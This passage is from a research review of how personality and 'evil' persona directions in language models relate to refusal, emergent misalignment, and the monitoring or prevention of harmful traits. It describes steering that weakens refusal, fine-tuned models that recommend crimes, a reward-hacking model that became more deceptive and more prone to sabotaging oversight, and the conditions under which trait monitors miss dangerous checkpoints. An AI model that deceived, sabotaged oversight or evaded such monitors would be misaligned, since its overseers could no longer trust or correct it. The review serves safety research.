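Overlap with a single refusal direction is only part of the cause. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed this overlap from their vectors, the average effect on compliance shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model. Later layers could recreate some of the removed overlap. Refusal may also depend on several directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found. If so, a vector at right angles to one direction can still weaken another.

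### Steering can weaken refusal whatever the trait

In Llama, steering toward either end of any Big Five trait raised compliance far above 3.8%. Even high neuroticism, the safest of the ten vectors, more than doubled the rate. If a vector weakened refusal only by pointing away from it, the opposite vector should have strengthened refusal, but both weakened it. Much of the effect seems to come from disturbing the activations, with the choice of trait determining its size.

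Li, Yang and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. This is a serious gap because *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors built from harmless data also reduced refusals of harmful requests, and Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, describe earlier research in which random vectors did the same. If random vectors also raised Llama's compliance to about 60%, the increase would not be specific to the dark personas.

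### Is Gemma resistant, or was the push too small?

The steering in *Persona Non Grata* may have been too weak to have much effect on Gemma. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret the flat rates in Gemma and the larger Qwen model as a sign that these models resist steering, but they used a vector of length 1 in every model, and activation sizes differ enormously between models. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), vectors for positive and negative sentiment were more than 10,000 units long in the middle layers of a small Gemma-3 model and less than 25 units long in those of a small Llama-3.2 model. A vector of length 1 is about 0.01% as long as the Gemma vectors and at least 4% as long as the Llama vectors. *Persona Non Grata* used different models from these families, so the exact figures don't carry over.

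A fairer comparison would scale the push to the length of each activation, written ‖h‖:

h' = h + c‖h‖v̂

With c = 0.1, for example, the push is always a tenth as long as the activation it changes. Wu and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models appeared easier to steer than smaller ones when the strength was fixed. They could no longer detect this trend once they scaled the push and chose the best layer and strength for each model using separate test concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales its vectors in the same way, because a fixed strength can be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another.

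Stronger steering does not necessarily make a dark persona comply more, however. Li, Yang and colleagues also steered two 32-billion-parameter models that reason before they answer, with α = 4. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the conscientious and agreeable persona complied with 60.0% of requests and the combined dark persona with 25.6%, slightly less than the neutral persona's 28.8%. They attribute the high neutral rate to the stronger steering, but the neutral persona has no trait vector to strengthen, so 28.8% is probably the model's ordinary rate under these conditions. In QwQ-32B, steering made little difference on average.

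### Does a trait's meaning predict compliance?

Helping with a harmful request isn't a very good test of a dark trait. A Machiavellian pursues its own advantage and has little reason to help a stranger without getting something in return. An agreeable person tends to go along with what others want, and a conscientious one does a thorough job. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the persona steered to be conscientious and agreeable was enthusiastic and helpful in its replies, and treated harmful requests as legitimate tasks. If the two vectors partly represent obliging the user, the result is much less paradoxical. That possibility is also a reason to test a kindness vector on harmful requests before relying on it to make a model safer.

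When a model is prompted to adopt a persona, the persona's meaning predicts compliance fairly well. The model can infer from a description how such a person would respond to a harmful request, and different models make similar inferences, though carelessness sometimes matters more than malice. In steering experiments, the name of a trait has so far been a poor predictor. With the same dark vectors, compliance was about 60% in Llama and 4% in the larger Qwen model, and where steering had a clear effect, kind or ambitious personas were often less safe than dark ones. Without random-vector controls and comparable steering strengths, even Llama's high rates are weak evidence that dark traits in particular make a model comply.

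## Are dark traits the same as the "evil" or misaligned-persona direction?

The evidence suggests that Dark Triad directions partly overlap with the "evil" and misaligned-persona directions, but most of it comes from models in which nobody measured a Dark Triad trait. Researchers have studied "evil" directions far more than Dark Triad ones. Anthropic computed a vector for evil, and several groups have found directions that control emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behavior after narrow fine-tuning). If these were the same as the directions for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, findings about them would also apply to the dark traits.

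### Malice and self-interest

Anthropic uses "evil" to mean malice, where hurting people is the aim. The dark core is a tendency to pursue one's own benefit and to accept harming others to get it. A Machiavellian who sells worthless insurance to pensioners loses interest once they have no money left, whereas a malicious seller would keep tormenting them.

Self-interest and malice predict different choices. Suppose a model can destroy $10 of another player's money. In one version, this earns the model $5, and in the other it costs the model $1. A purely self-interested model would do it only in the first version, while a malicious one would do it in both. The definitions still overlap somewhat, because the dark core also covers sadism and spite, in which harming others is itself rewarding, though neither is one of the three Dark Triad traits.

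Studies of emergent misalignment use a definition that mixes intent and content. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, counts a reply as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes illegal or unethical acts. A stated desire for more power does not count. A model could therefore be grandiose without being counted as misaligned, and one that recommends tax fraud would be counted as misaligned even if it meant no harm.

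Malice and self-interest may be less distinct in models than they are by definition. Lulla and colleagues' Machiavellian training also raised the models' self-rated pleasure in other people's pain, which is closer to malice than to self-interest.

### Adding and removing the misalignment direction

Adding Anthropic's evil vector makes a model talk about unethical acts. Anthropic also trained models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to math problems, and they became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. Subtracting the matching vector afterwards reversed each change but made the models less capable. Since the math errors raised three different traits at once, either the training moved the models in three directions or the three vectors have something in common.

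*Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* gives rates for a close relative of the evil vector. Its researchers computed the direction from the difference between a misaligned model's bad replies and aligned replies, so it comes from observed misbehavior and not from a description of evil. Adding it in the middle layers made up to 50% of replies misaligned. They also tested the reverse, by ablating the direction in a model that bad medical advice had made misaligned:

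h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The formula sets the activation's projection onto v̂ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Misaligned replies fell from 11.25% to 0% when the researchers ablated a separate direction at each layer, and to 1% when they ablated the same direction at every layer.

This is strong evidence that the direction matters for the misbehavior, but the direction may contain more than misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction the same way, from 50 pairs of replies, and warns that it may also encode differences in content or style. For example, a misaligned reply about making money mentions crimes while an aligned one mentions freelance work, so the average difference includes crime as a topic.

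### How OpenAI found the "toxic persona"

Without naming a trait in advance, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The copies then misbehaved on unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

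The search for the cause had four steps:

1. They gave the original and the fine-tuned models the same 44 questions and recorded the activity of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen after the harmful training, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o and suppressed the promising ones in the misaligned copies, using the strongest push that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent.
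4. For the ten features that controlled misalignment best, they read the texts that activated each one most.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Its activity rose in every misaligned copy, and the size of the change perfectly separated those copies from ones trained on good advice.

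Amplifying the feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. In Berg and Lulla's experiment, by contrast, both amplifying and suppressing the dark features increased endorsement of harm in moral dilemmas. After OpenAI rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers, their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

A small amount of benign fine-tuning reversed most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. With a similar amount of correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%. The copy fine-tuned on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so that training seems to have suppressed the misaligned persona without removing the coding habit that had brought it out.

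Steering with the toxic persona feature produces a comically evil villain who does not look very Machiavellian. The villain recommends bank robbery to a stranger, which a skilled manipulator would be unlikely to do. Most of the other nine features are about sarcasm, satire or fiction. For example, one is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on ironic descriptions of what not to do.

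The features also have different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. The directions of the ten features are more alike than those of random features, but they are not identical. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave users more harmful advice.

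Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks by getting a high score without doing the work. It scored 0% on their misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Deceiving to get a higher score, without open malice, is roughly what one would expect from a Machiavellian. So the feature may respond to something broader than malice, though it could also reflect malice too faint for the test to detect.

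### What harmful training takes away

Training on bad advice weakens some features and strengthens others. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Of the ten that most reduced misalignment when amplified, most were active on text that answers questions, explains things or gives advice, and one was active on expressions of grief and remorse.

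The strongest repairing feature, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was the one whose activity had fallen furthest. It is the most active feature on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Negative steering with it made replies creative and whimsical, and positive steering made them clear and practical. Amplifying it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of replies incoherent. The other repairing features all increased incoherence.

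Some evidence counts against a single line running from good to evil, on which taking away good would be the same as adding evil. When OpenAI steered the original GPT-4o against the best repairing features, many of them did little to make it misaligned, whereas the toxic features could both cause misalignment and repair it. OpenAI used one fixed strength in this test, so stronger steering might have had more effect. Sun and Zhang saw a similar asymmetry with altruism, where steering strongly away from it sometimes made a model more generous.

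A model can therefore become less helpful without developing stronger dark traits, and suppressing a dark direction might not restore whatever normally keeps a model well behaved.

### Does removing "evil" make a model better or worse?

*Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison between dark-trait and "evil" directions. It maps the Big Five, the Dark Triad, and traits studied mainly in language models, such as evil and sycophancy, in the same activation space. The relations among the traits stayed highly stable when harmful fine-tuning made a model misaligned, and vectors from the original model could also control misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Harmful training therefore seems to shift a model's position along these directions while leaving the directions themselves largely unchanged.

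Even if the map of traits is stable, the Machiavellianism vector could be close to the evil vector or far from it. The abstract doesn't report any cosines between the vectors, which would show how close they are.

In their abstract, Aneja and colleagues report intervening on the evil vector and on their own "Semantic Valence Vector", both of which they describe as isolating social valence (roughly, how good or bad the model is toward others). Ablating these directions raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying them reduced it to below 3%. Taken literally, the result for the evil vector is the reverse of what Anthropic found.

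If the vectors point from bad to good, that would explain the amplification result but not the ablation result, assuming ablation means the projection formula above. That formula gives the same answer for v̂ and −v̂ because the two minus signs cancel.

The effect of ablation or amplification does depend on where zero lies relative to the average projections of aligned and misaligned replies onto the evil vector. Suppose these averages are 1 and 5, respectively. Ablation sets the projection to 0, which is on the aligned side. In another model, the averages might be −6 and −2, so ablation would move the model past the misaligned average. If "amplifying" means multiplying the existing projection, tripling −2 gives −6, which is the aligned average. With these numbers, an ordinary evil vector would produce both of Aneja and colleagues' results, and those results would not contradict Anthropic's.

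Alternatively, "ablating" could mean subtracting a vector that points toward good. More surprisingly, the direction might help a model recognize evil, so removing it would leave the model unable to tell which replies to avoid. This would fit the word "guardrails", but it fits badly with Anthropic's finding that adding an evil vector makes a model talk about unethical acts. The abstract does not define the operations or the sign of the directions, so although its figures are good evidence that these directions strongly affect misalignment, they are poor evidence that evil protects against it.

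The timing of an intervention can also reverse its effect. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misalignment direction. Misaligned replies rose from about 24% to about 50%, while random directions of matched size caused no such rise. Conversely, Anthropic had found that steering a model toward evil during training kept it from becoming evil.

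Both results make sense if training changes the weights until the projection reaches whatever level best fits the data:

learned shift = shift that fits the data − shift supplied by steering

Suppose fitting the bad-advice training data requires a shift of 4 along the steered direction. If researchers steer by −3 during training, the weights have to learn a shift of 7, all of which remains when the steering stops. With steering of +3, they learn a shift of only 1.

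This explanation does not cover every method. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, projected a small set of directions out of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout training, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%. Training can adjust the weights to compensate for subtracting a fixed amount, but projection cancels any movement along the chosen directions. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data.

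| Study | Intervention | When | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* | Project out | After training | 11.25% → 0% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Project out | After training | 21% → 10% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Steer away | During training | about 24% → about 50% |
| Nadaf | Project out | During training | 27.7% → 0% |
| Nadaf | Add | No harmful training | up to 45.4% |
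| Aneja and colleagues | "Ablate" | Probably after training | above 40% |
| Aneja and colleagues | "Amplify" | Probably after training | below 3% |

The studies used different models and questions, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable across rows.

### One direction or a family of them?

Dark traits and the misaligned persona could lie on one good–bad axis, share a core with separable parts, or come from largely unrelated mechanisms. Drake and Eberstadt's work is the best evidence against the simplest version of the single axis, in which a model becomes evil by losing its safety training. They measured movement after fine-tuning both back toward the raw model, before its training as an assistant, and toward a misaligned persona. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.04.

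All four versions of the assistant model moved about equally far back toward the raw model, including those trained on harmless, secure code. Only one moved toward the persona, and only that one showed much misaligned behavior. It had learned insecure code through LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and 3.41% of its replies were misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights on the same insecure code, the rate was 0.34% and the model moved slightly away from the persona. But updating all the weights on bad medical advice made about 22% of replies misaligned. Whether a dataset brings out the persona can therefore depend on the training method, so dark behavior in the training data doesn't guarantee a dark character.

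Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the direction causes misalignment by taking it from one fine-tuned model and adding it to another that shared only the original pretraining. This made 2.83% of replies misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, which is a real but small effect. Ablating the direction in a badly misaligned model left about half of the misalignment in place, which suggests that other directions contribute.

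The persona direction in the raw model and the one in the assistant version had a cosine of about 0.80, but this fell to about 0.31 after whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The correction is needed because a model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, regardless of the text, and this can make unrelated vectors look similar. A high uncorrected cosine between a psychopathy vector and an evil vector would therefore be weak evidence that they are the same.

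Nadaf found more sharing, using a better-controlled contrast. The model read each reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical both times, its content could not explain the difference in activations. Nadaf did this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and kept four directions for each. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 by chance. The core shared across the areas overlapped by only 0.18 with a core for writing style.

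When these directions were added to the untouched model, up to 45.4% of its replies were misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. Nadaf's prompts contrasted recklessness with caution, without mentioning cruelty. Recklessness is part of psychopathy, and in *Persona Non Grata*, prompts describing a careless person made several models comply with harmful requests. So some of what researchers call an evil persona may be indifference to consequences. Nadaf's results come from a single model, though, and a prompt about a "dangerously" reckless speaker could well suggest ill will too.

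*Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* estimates the balance between shared and separate parts for vectors from different kinds of misalignment. A shared component accounts for 60–80% of the similarity structure, and components specific to one domain contribute 20–40%. To see what such a split would mean for dark traits, write two vectors of length 1 as

v̂₁ = √s · core + √(1 − s) · own part₁

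v̂₂ = √s · core + √(1 − s) · own part₂

If the parts unique to each vector are at right angles to each other and to the shared core, the cosine between the vectors is s. With s = 0.7, adding one unit of a Machiavellianism vector would also shift the model's activations 0.7 units along the evil vector. The two vectors would be different, but a researcher who steered with only one could easily mistake it for the other.

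Removing what two trait directions share may not separate their effects on behavior. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) forced the steering directions for the Big Five traits to be at right angles to each other. Steering toward one trait still affected others, and its effect could be weaker. Later layers can mix directions that were independent at the layer where the researchers added them, so dark traits may be inseparable in behavior even if their vectors are distinct.

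The overlap could also come from the geometry of a model's features rather than from a character. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose that models store many features in overlapping directions, so training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbors. If training raises activity along a target direction by 10 units, a harmful feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the target rises by 3. On this account, a model could become cruel after learning to be careless because the two features lie close together, and how much training one dark trait strengthens another would depend on the pair.

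*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) goes further and disputes that fine-tuned models converge on a common misalignment direction. It found that the distance between a question's activations and those of the training data strongly predicts how evil the answer will be. If training had simply activated an evil persona, that persona should appear whatever the subject. This is a good argument against a persona that is always active, but a weaker one against a persona that some questions elicit more than others. It also doesn't explain why ablating one direction removed nearly all misalignment in an earlier experiment.

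### A dark character or a damaged cast?

Most of these accounts assume that harmful training replaces a good character with a bad one. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that such training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and matched versions on secure code. Each version answered 30 questions about moral values as each of 100 characters, ten times per question.

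The models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the six-point scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning itself. The models lost no detectable general knowledge, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 questions in a simple table-lookup test correctly, so it could still follow instructions.

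Costa and Vicente also looked for the damage in the activations of a large Qwen3 model. They gave it 1,000 character descriptions and calculated how many directions effectively carry the differences among them:

effective dimensions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Four directions with equal variance give 4. Variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52, or about 1.9, because one direction holds most of the variance. Moving every character the same distance toward evil would leave this number unchanged, so such a shift can't explain a fall. In the last layer, the number fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra fall was half a percentage point. The effect is small, and it comes from one training run per condition.

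The models' answers are better evidence against a simple dark character. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to caring and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, which answered without a role, rated almost every moral value highly. This looks more like a habit of agreeing with everything than like psychopathy. Such a habit also inflates SD3 scores, which makes the SD3 a poor test of misaligned models.

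*Persona corruption and role miscasting* gives more support to a change of character. Its researchers compared directions for many roles before and after harmful training, and the results suggest that the roles shifted in a single direction. The assistant and the default role shifted most. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that such a shift can coexist with some loss of distinctions among characters. The shift has stronger causal support, however, because steering against it reduced misalignment across the Qwen models. Nobody has yet shown that restoring the lost distinctions would do the same.

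### How close are the dark traits to evil?

Dark traits and the misaligned persona are unlikely to lie on a single good–bad axis, unless "good" means something much narrower than kindness. On such an axis, the kindest character should always be the safest, but steering Llama toward conscientiousness and agreeableness made it comply with more harmful requests than any dark persona did. The weak effect of steering against helpful features is also evidence against a single axis. A single axis would, however, explain why training on any Dark Triad questionnaire raised the scores for all three traits, and why the toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned copy of GPT-4o.

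Dark traits and the misaligned persona are also unlikely to have wholly unrelated mechanisms. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a correlation between wrong answers' projections onto a Machiavellianism vector and bad behavior after training. This is the most direct published link between a Dark Triad vector and emergent misalignment, although a vector for villainy in general could produce the same correlation.

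The dark traits and the misaligned persona seem to share a core but have separable parts, and the traits probably differ in how much of that core they contain. Psychopathy may well be the closest to the misaligned persona, because it combines callousness with the recklessness in Nadaf's prompts. Machiavellianism shares the persona's dishonesty, but the persona's crude suggestions show little Machiavellian calculation. Narcissism is probably the furthest away. Of Lulla and colleagues' models, those trained on narcissistic answers showed the smallest increases in harm endorsement and in pleasure at others' pain. A model that only boasts or expresses a wish for more power would also not count as misaligned under OpenAI's definition.

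## Can trait directions warn of harmful behavior or prevent it?

Trait directions can fairly reliably detect when fine-tuning is making a model misaligned, at least when researchers have already studied similar training. They are less reliable for preventing harmful behavior, because changing one trait can also change how readily a model refuses requests. Almost all of this research uses traits outside the Dark Triad, such as sycophancy, honesty and conscientiousness, so applying it to Machiavellianism or psychopathy is partly guesswork.

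### Screening training data

Anthropic measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a persona vector and how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. The two correlated strongly. Developers would rather know before training, though, so Anthropic also tried to predict the movement from the training data. For each example, the method compares the reply in the data with the reply the model would have given by itself:

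projection difference = average of (h for the reply in the data − h for the model's own reply) · v̂

Subtracting the model's own reply matters because the question also affects the activations. A question about Iago's plan in *Othello* would probably raise the projection onto an evil vector for both answers, so only the difference between them indicates what the model would learn.

The projection difference was good at predicting which traits each of Anthropic's flawed datasets would produce. Anthropic then tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring samples usually showed less. This held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. For example, some requests for romantic roleplay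 activated the sycophancy vector, which a reader might not expect.

Screening depends on choosing the right vector. In the experiment with 20 sets of wrong answers by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, projections onto a Machiavellianism vector predicted later misbehavior well. Projections onto a dishonesty vector barely predicted it, even though dishonesty would have been the obvious trait to screen for. The Machiavellianism result is also the best evidence that a Dark Triad vector could be useful for screening.

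### Monitoring a model during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that checks a model every ten training steps. It uses seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They computed each direction from the original model by subtraction, using five prompts that encouraged the trait, five that discouraged it and 30 questions, then scaled it to length 1.

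At each checkpoint (a saved version of the partly trained model), they ran 115 ordinary prompts and averaged the activations. The drift along a trait direction d̂ is

drift = (average h now − average h at the start) · d̂ / ‖average h at the start‖

Suppose the toy model's average activation moves from (1, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 2). Its projection onto the manipulation direction, (2, 1, 2) scaled to length 1, rises from 2 to 3.33. Dividing this rise of 1.33 by the starting activation's length, 2.45, gives a drift of 0.54. The division makes drift comparable across models, since the typical size of their activations differed by a factor of about 80.

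For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) to predict the share of misaligned replies from the seven drifts. Each forest acted as a monitor, raising an alarm when the predicted share was above 6%. A checkpoint counted as dangerous when the measured share was above 6%. They calibrated the monitors on insecure code, bad medical advice, harmless math, and a mostly harmless dataset that included some answers to harmful requests.

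The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs on three other datasets, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitors missed four of those (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

| What the monitor uses | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
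| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Evil vector alone | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Evil vector alone | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total drift in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The paper's main comparison is with the linear version of the evil vector, which missed only 3.7% of unsafe checkpoints but raised false alarms on a quarter of the safe ones. The advantage of the seven directions depends on the random forest, because with a linear method they missed far more than the evil vector did. The evil vector was also at a disadvantage because its readings came from 20 prompts instead of 115. Even so, the gap between the two random forests is large enough that the seven directions probably contain information that the evil vector lacks.

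The choice of traits also matters. The same random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for qualities such as humor, formality and warmth, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

### Harmless training also causes drift

Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's vocabulary, tone and format, which shifts its average activation. Trait directions pick up some of these changes, so harmless training can look like a change of character. In Llama and Gemma, training on math moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far.

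Distance alone is a poor guide, however, because long harmless training can also move a model far. When Nghiem and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmless examples, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis of drift went off at about 69% of checkpoints. That axis, which combines less harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking, accounts for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs. Two Llama runs moved equally far along it, yet one gave misaligned replies 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The monitor can only distinguish these runs by using the rest of the profile.

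In a more controlled test, the researchers started with a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behavior in extreme sports, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. In Llama, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, probably because both taught the model to tell sports stories instead of answering like an assistant. But the monitor predicted only about a fifth as much misalignment from the safe stories, and none of Llama's replies were misaligned after training on them. Across all four models, the monitors missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. These results are good evidence that the monitors detect more than general drift.

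The monitors rarely give advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The monitors are still useful for deciding when to run a full behavioral test, which takes much more computation because the model has to write replies and another model has to grade them.

The 1.8% figure also depends on calibrating the monitors on data similar to the test data. Two of the three test datasets consisted of bad advice, as did one of the calibration datasets. When the researchers left bad medical advice out of the calibration and tested on it, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint, and Llama's missed 85%. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models also missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though recalibrating it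 on that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%.

The monitor also raised no alarms for models that were already misaligned when training began. It measures change from the starting point, and those models did not have to change much to be dangerous.

### What would Dark Triad directions add?

None of the seven directions is a Dark Triad direction. Power-seeking comes closest, since one of its prompts instructs the model to steer conversations subtly to increase its importance, which is fairly Machiavellian and a little narcissistic. The opposite prompt calls for deference to human oversight, so the direction partly measures corrigibility.

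Power-seeking added little to the monitor. A version that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility performed as well as the full set, and one that used honesty alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. Adding Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy could hardly improve the results on this benchmark, because only four dangerous checkpoints were left to find.

Dark Triad directions might be more useful for harms that the standard misalignment questions don't detect. For example, the OpenAI model that learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on those questions but became more deceptive. Researchers could calibrate a monitor to predict manipulation or strategic lying, then compare versions that use the seven directions alone, the seven plus the three Dark Triad directions, and the seven plus three random directions.

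The Llama versions that Lulla and colleagues trained on dark and light questionnaire answers would be a good test case because the two kinds of training differ only in the answers. If drift along the Machiavellianism direction predicted manipulation better than drift along the psychopathy direction, it would be useful to monitor the traits separately. If all three trait directions predicted it equally well, a single direction for the dark core would probably be enough. The test could also include the directions Berg and Lulla used for steering, since amplifying them changed the same Llama model's answers about exploitation.

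### Supplying the trait during training

To prevent unwanted traits, Anthropic uses preventative steering, which adds the persona vector while the model trains and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The vector supplies part of the shift that the data would otherwise produce in the weights, so the weights change less during training.

In Anthropic's experiments, adding a trait's vector during training kept models from acquiring bad traits, with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training lowered MMLU scores more.

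Tang, Murillo and colleagues also tested how models respond to harmful requests in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), because MMLU does not measure safety. They trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, while steering with the matching vector at various strengths. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

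| Vector | Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering | Trait score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| | Qwen 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| | Qwen 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| | Qwen 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| | Qwen 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering with the hallucination vector during training reduced harmful compliance far more than it reduced hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucination data weakens refusal and that the steering counteracts this. Possibly this is because a model that makes things up answers questions it should decline, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to answer instead of declining. If the vector supplies that tendency during training, the weights don't have to learn it.

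The sycophancy vector had small and inconsistent effects on this test, but the larger Qwen model's compliance rose from 42% to 59% on another test of unsafe prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise. The large differences show that a good MMLU score is not evidence that the method leaves safety unchanged. A vector for psychopathy or Machiavellianism would need the same safety tests.

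A prompt can also supply the bad trait during training, a method called inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. This reduced misalignment on the standard test, but it returned under harmless system prompts, including one that told the model to be direct and honest. Preventative steering could hide a trait in the same way, so tests of it should include a range of system prompts.

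### Penalizing harmful features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize changes in specific SAE features during training instead of adding a vector. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. From the features that had changed most, they chose 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. They then fine-tuned the original again with an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes:

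total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (harmful change in the 20 features)²

The penalty adds up the squares for each feature, and λ sets its strength. If training raises a harmful feature's activity from 2 in the original model to 5, the feature adds 3² = 9 to the sum. If its activity falls to 1, it adds nothing. Features whose loss is associated with misalignment add to the sum only when their activity falls.

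Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the same 20 features while training on six kinds of harmful data, such as bad legal advice and vulnerable code. At a fairly high λ, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models remained almost as good at the narrow task of giving bad advice on one subject. Penalizing random features, or the ones that had changed most, did not work as well. The method also balanced preventing misalignment and learning the task better than preventative steering did.

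Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. The evidence suggests that the model had begun to use other features at or before the penalized layer. Adding newly found features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. If this also happens with dark traits, penalizing a "Manipulation and control" feature might delay manipulation without preventing it, and a monitor that tracked only that feature would miss the shift to other features.

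### Training a model to reject bad traits

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to make models refuse harmful requests without training them on any. They used a training set of 66 short statements, teaching the model to agree with 45 that express conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and to disagree with 21 about sycophancy, hallucination and malice.

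In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) later used only undesirable statements, which the model learns to reject. Several, such as "I take advantage of others" and "I get back at others", could have come from a Dark Triad questionnaire.

Ordinary fine-tuning on so few statements might teach only the answers. Both papers therefore use latent adversarial training, which repeats two steps:

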